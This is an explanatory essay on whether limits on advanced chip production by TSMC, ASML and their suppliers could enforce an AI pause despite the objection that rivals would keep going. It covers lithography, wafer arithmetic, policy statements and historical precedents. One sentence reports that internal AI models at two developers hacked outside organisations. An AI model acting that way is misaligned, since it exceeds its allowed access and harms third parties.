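# Limiting AI Through Chip Manufacturing: TSMC, ASML and the Objection That Bad Actors Will Continue

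## How AI chips are made, and why so few firms can make them

Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models on specialised chips, and the largest developers buy hundreds of thousands of them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the advanced AI chips, and it prints their finest patterns with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. People call a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers a chokepoint, because anyone who controls those suppliers can control the product.

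Some AI safety researchers and campaigners want a pause, meaning a stop to training more capable models for a set time or until set conditions are met. A common objection is that careful developers would stop and careless ones would carry on. But if everyone's chips come from the same few factories, limits on those factories would affect the careless developers too. How well that would work depends a good deal on how chips are made and how many a large training run needs.

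### Why training takes so many chips

To train a model, a computer runs examples through it, measures the error, adjusts billions of the model's internal numbers to reduce the error, and repeats the process many times. Almost all of this work is multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and people in the field call computing power "compute". An AI chip is a processor built for these calculations and normally used in data centres. The H100, which the American chip designer Nvidia launched in 2022, performs about $10^{15}$ FLOP a second at the precision common in training.

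Now take a frontier training run, that is, the training of a model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Outside estimates put the largest runs of 2025 at around $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that an H100 achieves 40% of its rated speed. It then completes about $3.5 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP a day, and the run takes

$$\frac{5\times10^{26}}{3.5\times10^{19}} \approx 14\ \text{million chip-days}.$$

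A training run that would take one chip nearly 40,000 years takes 100,000 chips a little under five months. Newer chips are several times faster, but training runs have also grown. The chips must constantly exchange intermediate results, so developers put them in one building or a few closely linked ones.

### From a design to a working processor

Nvidia designs processors but owns no chip factory, so it pays a contract manufacturer, known as a foundry, to make them. Its engineers laid out the H100's 80 billion transistors with specialist software, most of which comes from Synopsys, Cadence and a subsidiary of Siemens. The finished design is a long series of patterns, one or more for each layer of the chip. A mask shop writes each pattern onto a plate called a mask.

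The factory, or fab, starts with wafers, polished discs of silicon 300 millimetres across. ASML's *Strategic report*, in its 2025 annual report, describes the cycle that builds one layer. A machine deposits a thin film of conductor, insulator or semiconductor. Another covers the film with a light-sensitive coating, the photoresist. The lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto the coating, and baking and developing fix the pattern. Reactive gases then etch away the film wherever the coating leaves it bare. Sometimes a beam of ions then adjusts the silicon's electrical properties. Finally, the fab removes the remaining photoresist and repeats the cycle for the next layer. A wafer passes through hundreds of steps and can take up to six months to finish.

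The finished wafer is covered with identical rectangles of circuitry, called dies. Some of them don't work, and the share that do is called the yield. A foundry's survival depends on its yield, because a wafer costs the same to process whether half of its dies work or nearly all of them do.

A processor die can multiply numbers far faster than ordinary memory can deliver them, so an AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another, with thousands of connections running down through the stack. The H100 has five working stacks of eight memory dies each. TSMC sets the processor and the stacks side by side on a slab of silicon that carries very fine wiring, then mounts the assembly on a base. This step is called advanced packaging, and in 2023 it limited the number of AI chips TSMC could deliver more than the supply of wafers did.

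Server makers then build the packaged processors into machines, and data centre operators connect thousands of these machines together. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so a hundred thousand of them draw up to 70 megawatts, not counting the cooling, the network or the other chips in the servers.

### How an EUV machine works

Lithography gets most of the attention in this debate because it sets how small the features on a chip can be. The smallest feature that a machine can print follows a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

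$$CD = k_1\,\frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

Here $CD$ (critical dimension) is the size of that feature, $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, and $NA$ (numerical aperture) describes how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus. The factor $k_1$ covers everything else, such as cleverer masks and better photoresist. Engineers have worked to lower it, but it cannot go below 0.25 for a single exposure of regular lines.

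The older method, DUV lithography, uses deep ultraviolet light. Its most advanced form, immersion lithography, uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and puts a thin film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. With $k_1$ at 0.27, the formula gives features of about 39 nanometres. That is close to the limit for this wavelength, so the only big improvement left was to use a much shorter one. EUV lithography uses extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nanometres. Its standard machines print features of about 13 nanometres, even with an aperture of only 0.33 and a less demanding $k_1$ of 0.32. The newest model, which ASML calls High NA, has an aperture of 0.55 and prints features of about 8 nanometres.

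Light of this wavelength is hard to produce. A generator shoots about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second across a vacuum chamber. A powerful carbon dioxide laser hits each droplet twice, first to flatten it and then to turn it into a plasma, a gas of charged atoms so hot that it glows at the right wavelength. Hydrogen flows through the chamber to keep tin off the first mirror, which gathers the light, but the mirror still wears out.

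The light is also hard to steer. Air and glass both absorb it, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors where older machines use lenses. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, a few nanometres thick, whose reflections add up. Even so, a mirror loses about 30% of the light that falls on it. The mask is a mirror too, with the pattern laid on top in a material that absorbs the light. Counting the mask, the light bounces eleven times on its way to the wafer, so only about 2% of it arrives ($0.7^{11} \approx 0.02$). This loss explains much of the machine's electricity use. In a 2020 comparison, an EUV machine drew 1.3 megawatts, ten times as much as an immersion DUV machine.

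EUV lithography took more than thirty years to develop. The Japanese engineer Hiroo Kinoshita showed the first EUV images in 1986, and ASML took up the idea in 1997. ASML's 2006 prototype needed 23 hours for one wafer. Canon and Nikon, which had led the lithography market, dropped out of EUV development. In 2012 ASML sold a 23% stake to Intel, Samsung and TSMC, largely to pay for the work, but it didn't have machines fit for mass production until around 2018. The current standard model weighs nearly 200 tons, costs roughly $180 million or more and exposes 220 wafers an hour. ASML describes itself as the world's only manufacturer of EUV systems, though it still competes with Canon and Nikon in DUV.

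### Making fine patterns without EUV

DUV machines still print most layers, even on advanced chips, because most layers don't need the finest features. They can also print patterns finer than 39 nanometres if the fab exposes the same layer more than once.

Suppose a chip needs parallel wires spaced 40 nanometres apart, from the start of one to the start of the next, but the machine can print them no closer than 80. The fab can print and etch every second wire, then use another mask to print the ones in between. If the second pattern lands 3 nanometres to the left, the gaps are alternately 3 nanometres too narrow and 3 too wide, and some of the chips fail. Another method avoids part of this alignment problem. The fab prints coarse lines, coats their side walls with a thin film and removes the lines, leaving two fine walls for each line. Repeating the process gives four. But this method produces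 only long parallel lines, so the fab needs further exposures to cut them to length.

Either way, the fab has to buy more masks and do more rounds of deposition and etching. Each machine also finishes fewer wafers. An immersion machine that exposes 300 wafers an hour finishes only 75 if the layer takes four passes, about a third of what an EUV machine finishes in a single pass. The extra steps also lower yield. In a hypothetical process where repeated exposures add 40 steps and each step ruins half a percent of the dies, $0.995^{40}$, or 82%, survive. The other 18% are lost in addition to the dies the fab was already losing.

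ASML also argues that EUV's single exposure means fewer masks and steps and better yield, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. The industry's record partly supports ASML's claim. TSMC's first 7 nm process entered mass production in 2018 without EUV and was a commercial success. Intel also went without EUV for its 10 nm process, which had about the same density, but the process arrived years late, partly because of the repeated exposures. So a fab can make advanced chips without EUV, but at higher cost and with much more risk. Chinese chipmakers, which cannot buy EUV machines, work this way today.

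### What "7 nm" and "3 nm" mean

Names like "3 nm" are confusing because nothing on the chip measures 3 nanometres. The number roughly matched a real dimension, such as the length of a transistor's gate, until around the end of the 1990s. It is now a label for a generation of manufacturing. In TSMC's 7 nm process, the most closely spaced wires repeat about every 40 nanometres. For the 3 nm generation, the industry's roadmap lists wires that repeat every 24 nanometres and gates every 48.

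Process names are useful for comparing one company's processes, but much less so for comparing processes from different companies. TSMC's 5 nm process packs in more transistors than its 7 nm process, and they use less power for the same work. In 2021 Intel renamed a version of its 10 nm process Intel 7, reasonably, because rivals sold similar density under that number. Transistors per square millimetre are a better comparison, and yield matters at least as much, but companies rarely publish yield figures.

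### TSMC and its two rivals

The most quoted figure, that TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, comes from a 2021 study by the Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association. The study found that in 2019 Taiwan had 92% of the capacity for making logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) below 10 nm, and South Korea had the other 8%. Intel has since started making chips in that class, and TSMC now makes advanced chips in Arizona as well as Taiwan, so the exact percentage is no longer reliable. More recently, the market researcher TrendForce estimated that TSMC had about 70% of all foundry revenue in 2025, and Samsung about 7%, though this broader measure includes older processes. TSMC's share of AI chips is higher than 70%, and it makes the main AI processors of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

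Samsung and Intel are hardly behind TSMC in timing. By the end of 2025 all three companies had started production of what they regard as the 2 nm generation or its equivalent. In density, Samsung and Intel trail by about one generation. Before production began, the analysis firm TechInsights estimated 313 million transistors per square millimetre for TSMC's process, 238 million for Intel's and 231 million for Samsung's. The larger gap is in yield and customers. Samsung began making 3 nm chips in 2022, some months before TSMC, but struggled to make enough good ones, and the big orders went to TSMC. Intel in 2025 was still making its most advanced chips almost entirely for itself. ASML's *Financial performance*, another part of the 2025 annual report, describes a foundry business led by a single major company, with some signs of recovery among the others. Both rivals own EUV machines and know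 how to use them, so customers would try them first if TSMC stopped.

Few firms can make AI chips, partly because it is so expensive. TSMC alone invested about $40 billion in 2025. But Intel has also spent heavily, so cost doesn't fully explain it. Experience also matters, because a foundry raises its yield by processing huge numbers of wafers and finding what went wrong on each. The company with the most customers therefore learns fastest, which attracts more customers.

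### ASML's output and the firms behind it

ASML sells few machines each year. Its 2025 sales included 48 EUV systems, up from 44 in 2024, and four of the 48 were High NA. It also sold 279 DUV systems, down from 374.

Output is now rising quickly. In July, ASML (2026) said it could make around 65 standard EUV machines and around 130 immersion DUV machines in 2026. It planned to raise capacity for each by 30% in 2027, to about 85 and 170, and was looking into another 30% for 2028. Three months later, it still expected demand to exceed supply in both years. The trade news site Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reported that ASML sold 113 new lithography systems of all types in the third quarter and that some customers were already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030.

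In January, ASML (2026) also reported an order backlog of €38.8 billion for the end of 2025, counting all accepted orders for machines not yet recorded as sales. ASML sold €24.5 billion worth of machines in 2025, so the backlog equaled about 19 months of sales at that year's pace. EUV machines accounted for €25.5 billion of the backlog, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q4 2025 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript*.

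New machines are only part of the world's chipmaking capacity. About 95% of the systems ASML sold over the past thirty years are still running, and owners can often buy upgrades that make them faster. The current standard EUV model processes 37% more wafers an hour than the one before it.

ASML designs and assembles its machines but relies on about 5,100 suppliers for most parts and modules, and several of them are the only source of what they make. Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany polishes the mirrors, and Trumpf, also German, builds the lasers that hit the tin. The light source around the lasers comes from Cymer in San Diego, which ASML bought in 2013. This American content is one reason the US government has a say over a Dutch product. China also has a little leverage, because the machines contain magnets that need rare earths. ASML began preparing in early 2024 for Chinese limits on rare earth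 exports.

Lithography is only one step in the cycle, and a fab that lacked any of the other machines couldn't make chips either. American and Japanese companies make most of those machines.

| Stage | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) |
| EUV mirrors | Carl Zeiss SMT (Germany) |
| Lasers for the EUV light source | Trumpf (Germany) |
| EUV light source | Cymer (United States, owned by ASML) |
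| Blank EUV masks | Hoya, AGC (Japan) |
| Coating and developing photoresist | Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Deposition and etching | Applied Materials, Lam Research (United States), Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Inspection | KLA (United States), Lasertec (Japan) |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
| Making and packaging AI processors | TSMC (Taiwan) |

Some of these companies are easier to replace than others. Several companies can etch a wafer, and a customer who lost one of them could switch to another after some difficult months of adjustment. Three companies make HBM, and SK Hynix had more than half of the market in 2025. EUV machines and their mirrors each have only one supplier. ASML also says that engineers with the skills it needs are scarce and that other industries can rarely spare them, so money alone would not quickly produce a second supplier.

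### How many wafers a large cluster needs

Making the processors for an AI data centre doesn't take a noticeable share of the world's chip production, even though it requires all this machinery.

The H100's die has an area of 814 square millimetres, close to the largest that a standard lithography machine can print in one go (26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres). A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer of diameter $d$, when each has area $S$, is

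$$N \approx \frac{\pi d^2}{4S} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2S}}$$

where the second term removes the incomplete dies around the edge. With $d = 300$ and $S = 814$ this gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63. The gaps between dies and the unusable rim take a few more, so call it 60. If 80% of them work (an assumption, since TSMC does not publish the figure), a wafer yields about 50 good processors. A cluster of 100,000 processors then needs about 2,000 wafers.

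TSMC's largest sites can each start more than 100,000 wafers a month, so each could start 2,000 in less than a day.

The same calculation can be done for ASML's machines. If the H100 needs EUV for 15 of its layers, 2,000 wafers need 30,000 exposures. A current machine running nonstop at 220 exposures an hour would finish in six days. In real fabs, each machine averaged closer to 1,000 exposures a day between 2019 and 2022, and at that rate the job takes a month. One EUV machine could therefore cover the processors for a dozen such clusters in a year, and ASML has the capacity to build about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. Most of the world's EUV capacity goes into phones, computers and memory.

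Several corrections raise this number. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100, joins two dies of about this size in each processor, so 100,000 Blackwell processors need some 4,000 wafers. Memory takes more wafers than the processors do. Each H100 has five stacks of eight memory dies, so 100,000 H100s contain 4 million. If each die measures about 110 square millimetres and the yield is again 80%, the dies use nearly 9,000 wafers. Packaging 100,000 H100s takes about 3,400 more, since roughly 30 fit on one packaging wafer. Analysts put TSMC's packaging capacity at the end of 2023 at perhaps 15,000 wafers a month, so a single large cluster took up about a week of it, which helps explain why packaging ran short when wafers did not.

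These numbers are a problem for anyone who hopes to limit AI by controlling chip factories. Cutting the output of AI chips by half, or even by nine-tenths, would still leave enough for several very large clusters a year. A small fab with poor yields could also matter. If it processed 5,000 wafers a month and only 20% of its dies worked, it would get 12 good dies per wafer, or 60,000 a month, enough for a 100,000-processor cluster in under two months. Its owner would still need memory, though. For processors like the H100, a cluster of that size takes 4 million working memory dies, already stacked, and three companies make nearly all of the supply.

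## The objection that others will continue if some stop

In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the standard objection to a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) quotes the remark and argues for talks with China anyway. Bessent said the same week that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", according to the news report *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). President Trump made a similar point, saying "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, Associated Press, 2026).

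People often put the objection as "bad actors will continue". A bad actor here is any state, company or group that would go on training dangerous models after others stopped. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Some capable actor will not stop.
2. That actor can get the means to continue, above all the chips.
3. Its progress would cancel the benefit of the pause, or make matters worse than if nobody had paused.
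4. So a pause is futile or harmful.

The conclusion that a pause is futile follows only if each step of the argument holds in a fairly strong form. Hardly anyone denies that some developers would keep training models, but they would make a pause futile only if they could build dangerous models about as soon as the careful developers would have. If they needed three times as long, the pause would still provide most of its benefit.

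People also give different reasons why a rival's progress would make matters worse. Bessent and Trump fear that the country with the best AI will dominate the others. Many safety researchers are more worried about carelessness. *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*, from Constellation Research, quotes one such warning from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that everyone could end up less safe if a slowdown only lets "the least cautious actors" catch up.

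### Two arguments that a pause would backfire

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Later that year the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would raise the risk of catastrophe. Belrose distinguished the pause that campaigners would design from the one that governments would probably adopt, which would leave some countries out because any country could gain so much, economically and militarily, by refusing to sign or by cheating. The researchers who cared least about safety would then work for laboratories in those countries, perhaps without leaving home. Illegal laboratories inside the pausing countries would rent computers abroad. Governments outside the pause would try to attract the investment, and as they caught up, the pausing countries would come under pressure to end the pause.

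Belrose also objected that safety researchers would have to test their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models during a pause. Because most proposals left hardware alone, Belrose argued, chips would keep improving and capability could jump suddenly when the pause ended.

Some of this has dated. A pause today would leave researchers with far more capable models to study than GPT-4, and a proposal to limit chip production would restrict hardware too. But the worry about countries outside the pause is as relevant as it was in 2023.

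Leicht, who works on international AI policy, wrote *Press Play To Continue* just after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres. The bill had support from people worried about jobs, electricity and the power of technology companies, as well as about catastrophe. Leicht expects such a coalition to take the easier step of passing a domestic moratorium before an election, and to leave the treaty for later. Compute, capital and talent would then move abroad, out of reach of democratic governments. Leicht considers a domestic pause without a treaty both the worst outcome and the most likely one, but doesn't think a treaty would be safe either, because a single country that stayed out could become a "compute haven".

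A supporter of a pause published a reply to Leicht with three main points. First, a pause gives people time to improve matters, whereas Leicht treats it as reshuffling the deck. Second, the US national security establishment would fight a one-sided pause, so the president would either veto it or negotiate an international one. Third, it matters little which country wins a race that probably ends in human extinction. Leicht conceded that the reshuffling argument needed more work but thought the prediction about the president was far too specific.

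Events since then have given each of them something. Trump does oppose a pause, as the reply predicted. But Trump has shown no sign of seeking an international one instead, and said in September that the US should not work with China on AI: "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot." (Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) has the full remarks.)

Leicht's compute haven would also have difficulty getting chips. Leicht considers it lucky that democracies control most of the supply chain, and the Sanders bill would ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without comparable laws. Leicht replies that supply chains move over time and that owners could gather existing chips in the haven. Both are possible, but the haven would be a much smaller problem if it needed ten years to build its own chip industry rather than two.

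### Amodei's position

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has used a form of the objection while also calling for a slowdown. A pause would stop his company, among others, so he has a clear commercial interest, but that doesn't settle whether he is right.

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 that pausing had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. He argued that they could learn a lot from current models, and that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He therefore wanted to slow down ("pacing"), but not to halt training.

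Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

Then on 6 December Amodei wrote that he would support a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). He still opposed a pause by the US alone. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reported that he put the chances of China joining at "very low" but thought it worth trying. He considered a global slowdown more likely, in which export and security measures would hold China back and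 the Chinese government would also limit AI that might threaten its rule.

Amodei's December statement does more than clarify his November position. Including China in a pause removes the fear that an authoritarian state will develop powerful AI first, but it doesn't address the lost benefits, which he had given as a separate reason in November. He now seems to think that a pause that really bound everyone would be worth losing those benefits. His remaining objection is mostly about feasibility.

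### Who would continue, and what they would need

The phrase "bad actors" covers several kinds of actor with very different needs.

A rival state needs more resources than any other actor that might continue. To stay at the frontier, it must buy, smuggle or make hundreds of thousands of chips, replace them as better ones appear, and supply the power and engineers to run them. China is the only country outside the American alliance system that could plausibly do this soon, and it already has large data centres, trained staff and chipmakers of its own.

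An AI company that moved abroad to avoid a pause would still depend on TSMC. It could relocate its staff and transfer its software in minutes, but it owns no fabs, so it would have to keep buying processors that TSMC makes. It would also need a host country with spare electricity and no pause of its own. If TSMC stopped supplying the processors, the company would gain little from moving beyond keeping the chips it already had.

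Small groups with rented or stolen chips are a long way from the frontier. With 1,000 H100s, a group would take nearly 40 years to match the largest training runs of 2025. Better training methods would shorten this. If they cut the required compute by two-thirds every year, after three years the same group could match a 2025 model in about a year and a half. So small groups matter more the longer a pause lasts. They could also steal a finished model, and a limit on chip production would do almost nothing to prevent this, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

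A party that signs an agreement and then cheats needs secrecy as well as chips. Anthropic is particularly worried about this case. In a passage that the Council on Foreign Relations quoted, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says AI is harder to police than nuclear arms because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". Still, a frontier cluster draws so much power that the cheating party would have to hide a large industrial site or disguise its purpose.

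| Who continues | What it would need | What a limit on new chips would do |
|---|---|---|
| Rival state | A steady supply of chips from abroad or from its own fabs, including memory | Slow it, until its own industry can replace the imports |
| Company that moves abroad | A willing host country and its old suppliers | Stop it from expanding |
| Small group | Rented or stolen chips, or a stolen model | Little at first, because it can use existing chips |
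| Signatory that cheats | Undeclared chips at a hidden or disguised site | Make undeclared chips harder to get |

The objection is easier to answer when the rivals are companies in the same country. Leaving China aside, a person quoted in Scientific American said of Anthropic's earlier call for a pause that "Elon Musk would never slow down." Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay, but that doesn't commit him to slowing down. A government can order every company on its territory to stop, however, so the objection applies to voluntary pauses but not to legally required ones.

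Much therefore depends on who pauses. If the US pauses alone, all of these actors remain free to continue, and the rival state is the main worry. A joint halt, meaning a pause or production limit that binds the main AI powers including the US and China, removes that worry for as long as both comply. The remaining risks are signatories that cheat, countries that never signed and small groups. More than 1,300 AI company employees signed a July 2026 open letter calling for something closer to a joint halt. The Center for American Progress describes it as urging the US government to back international efforts to pace AI development, and Fortune (2026) described the signatories' aim as a verifiable slowdown that held every company to the same rules at the same time. Bessent's remark is a good argument against an American pause without China, but it counts against a joint halt only if China would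 refuse one.

### Would China refuse?

Bessent's claim that China won't pause is a prediction, since Washington has never offered a joint halt. China's public statements don't settle the question. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes the commerce ministry's angry reaction in September to Amodei's first essay, which also asked Washington to keep chips and chipmaking machines from China. When a reporter asked about Amodei's offer of a global pause in December, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning neither accepted nor rejected a pause. She called for a global framework based on "broad consensus" to keep AI under control, The News International reported.

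The Center for American Progress argues that China has selfish reasons for restraint. The Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an AI system that escaped control and caused chaos would threaten that. The think tank also suggests that the party sees American companies, rushing under pressure from investors, as the most likely source of such a system. This is an inference about what Chinese leaders think, and they could believe all of it and still prefer to race. But President Xi has said publicly that AI must always remain under human control, so the concern is at least familiar to them.

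Someone in Beijing could also make Bessent's objection about the US, and with better evidence, because Trump said in September that the US "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to Al Jazeera.

Two situations from game theory could apply here. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers to continue whatever the other does, so a promise to stop is not credible without enforcement. In an assurance game, each side would rather stop if it could be sure the other would too, and the main obstacle is doubt. Amodei's December statement fits the assurance game, and Trump's remarks fit the prisoner's dilemma, at least as long as the US is ahead. Verification helps in both, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires penalties large enough to make cheating worse than complying.

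Past attempts at restraint have had mixed results. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments in splicing DNA. Scientists appear to have complied until a conference agreed on safety rules the following year. The pause was short and voluntary, and few laboratories could do the work.

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 is closer to the present case, because the parties were rivals. The US, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and within two months set off the largest bomb ever. Both events fit the objection. But the three main powers had gone nearly three years without testing, and France was too far behind them for its bomb to offset their pause. In 1963 the three agreed to a treaty that moved their tests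 underground.

Biological weapons are a worse precedent for trust. President Nixon gave them up in 1969 without waiting for anyone else, and a treaty banned them in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly built a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The West learned its true scale only when scientists defected around the end of the Cold War. The Soviet Union had the means to continue, but its progress did not make the American decision a mistake. The US probably lost little by stopping, since it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

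Nuclear weapons have spread less than people feared. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. One reason is that a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can track. Advocates of controlling AI through chips hope to limit its spread in a similar way.

These cases show that states sometimes stop, but not that they would stop with AI. Belrose made the good point that AI promises far more economic and military value than chemical weapons did. Germ weapons were of little use to a nuclear power, whereas businesses and armies already rely on AI.

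### Would a rival's progress cancel the benefit?

This depends partly on the size of the lead. Trump says the US leads "by a lot". Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023.

A little arithmetic shows what a lead of that size allows. Let $L$ be the lead in months and $P$ the length of a pause by the leader alone. Let $s$ be the rival's speed during the pause, as a fraction of the leader's speed before it. The rival overtakes during the pause if

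$$sP > L.$$

If the leader is seven months ahead and its rival continues at full speed ($s = 1$), the leader can pause for seven months before losing first place. If chip shortages halve the rival's speed, the leader can pause for fourteen months. A two-year pause, the top of Amodei's range, would require the rival to slow to below 29% of full speed ($7/24$).

But keeping first place isn't the only purpose of a pause. Suppose that dangerous models lie $D$ months of progress beyond the leader's current ones. Without a pause, the leader reaches them in $D$ months. If the leader stops for good and the rival carries on, the rival gets there in

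$$\frac{L + D}{s}$$

months. With $D = 12$, a rival at full speed takes 19 months, a delay of only seven. At half speed it takes 38, a delay of 26. So slowing a rival can gain a lot of time even if nothing stops it.

If American companies stopped, a rival might slow down even without chip controls, because followers learn from leaders. The Center for American Progress notes that the US accuses Chinese laboratories of "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the outputs. After a stop, those laboratories would have no newer American models to copy. But AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, so a rival that passed a certain point might speed up sharply.

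People also disagree about what the extra 26 months are worth. Someone who mainly fears that humans will lose control of AI should welcome the delay if researchers use it well. Bessent would presumably consider it a disaster, because China would develop advanced AI first.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the US cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would bring military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also count. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of those, Bauschard also asks why we should assume that the leading country would still control it. These are fair questions, but they don't show that a Chinese lead would be harmless, since a country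 could do a lot of damage with a lead in cyberattacks alone.

The claim that those who continue would be less careful is also weaker than it sounds. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their internal models had hacked outside organisations. A pause would therefore stop some developers who have had serious accidents, which counts in its favour even if others continue. The incidents don't show that Chinese laboratories are safer, since the American ones have stronger models and may disclose more.

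### What control of chips could and couldn't settle

One answer to the objection is to control chip production so that others can't get the means to continue. The AI researcher David Krueger would halt the production of advanced chips for everyone. Several people who raise the objection agree that controls should target chips. Chhabra (2025) testified to the US Senate for Anthropic that advanced chips and the tools to make them are the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic says that democracies have a "substantial lead in compute". This view is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing can slow China during a pause.

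If a worldwide production limit worked, it would matter much less whether China wanted to stop, because China could train only with the chips it already had and whatever it could make without the foreign companies. If the limit were only partly effective, China's progress would slow but not stop, and the arithmetic above would apply.

But even with chokepoints in chip manufacturing, the US would still have to be persuaded to offer an agreement, and China to sign it. The chokepoints are also not evidence that a pause is worth having. A patient who could have had a new drug in 2028 loses as much from a pause that everyone obeys as from one that some countries ignore, and safety researchers still have to find something useful to do with the time.

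## The proposal to halt or cap advanced chip production

The idea of regulating AI through ASML is slightly older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. In September 2022, the American policy columnist Matthew Yglesias (2022) asked in *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea* why AI laboratories took so few precautions. The founders of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic said they feared an AI takeover or human extinction, yet they connected their systems to the internet, which US law forbids for computers that deal with nuclear weapons.

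Yglesias blamed competition, since a laboratory that took precautions would fall behind one that didn't. Governments usually solve such problems by imposing a rule on every company, but an American rule wouldn't bind Chinese companies. If China pollutes its own rivers to make cheaper goods, Americans still have clean water, but they would suffer if a careless Chinese company won the AI race. Yglesias thought China could manage without foreign chips because it had its own chip designers and fabs. But a modern fab needs EUV machines, which took 17 years and $9 billion to develop and which only ASML could make.

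The campaign group PauseAI later applied the argument to the rest of the supply chain. Its paper *Implementing a Pause internationally* estimates that the hardware for training GPT-4 consisted of 25,000 Nvidia chips at $10,000 each, or $250 million in total. It names Nvidia, TSMC and ASML as the only companies able to do their parts of the work, and concludes that the chain is "relatively easy to control". That overstates the case a little, because Google also designs AI chips, and Samsung and Intel can make them. PauseAI wanted to begin with export controls and a record of sales. It expected cheaper chips and better training methods to weaken these measures, so it thought governments would have to keep tightening them and at some point "no longer allow hardware to become more capable".

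### Krueger's plan to remove the chips

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, would go further and remove all advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. He initiated the 2023 statement in which hundreds of AI researchers ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that companies were trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that does everything much better than people do. He thought it was about five years away if nobody intervened, and said that researchers did not know how to control it or show that it was safe. He said the main American argument against stopping was that China would then build it. "This is false," he said, because governments could get rid of the chips and the fabs, and the supply chain is concentrated enough to make this possible. He allowed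 that there might be cheaper ways.

Bessent and others predict what China would do if the US stopped alone. Krueger addresses a different claim, showing at most that governments acting together could keep everyone from building superintelligence. He places SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, behind Samsung and Intel, which he puts perhaps a few years behind TSMC. If TSMC, Samsung and Intel stopped making advanced chips, SMIC would become the most advanced chipmaker in the world without improving at all. The plan therefore works only if the Chinese government closes SMIC's advanced fabs or SMIC is too far behind to matter.

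Krueger wants an international agreement, with ways for each country to check on the others. His plan, set out in the spring of 2026, would close the fabs that make AI chips and shut down much of the business of companies that develop AI hardware. Governments would buy out the companies and retire the existing chips. Most of these chips are in data centres, which are hard to hide. For unaccounted-for chips, Krueger suggests buybacks, perhaps at well above the market price.

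A generous price would probably bring in chips from resellers and small companies. It wouldn't tempt a government that wanted the chips for a secret project, and it would give anyone who could still make them a reason to make more. The buyouts would also be expensive. ASML alone passed a market value of $700 billion in June 2026 (Casteels, 2026, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*).

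Governments would also have to prevent anyone from starting again. Krueger argues that no single TSMC employee knows how to make advanced chips, only the company as a whole. He thinks this is why Chinese industrial spies have had less success in chipmaking than in other industries. If he is right, anyone building a secret fab would have to recruit whole teams, which governments could watch for. He accepts that governments might have to monitor people who had worked in the industry, but says this would fall far short of mass surveillance. TSMC and ASML employ more than 100,000 people between them, though presumably only a fraction know enough to be worth monitoring.

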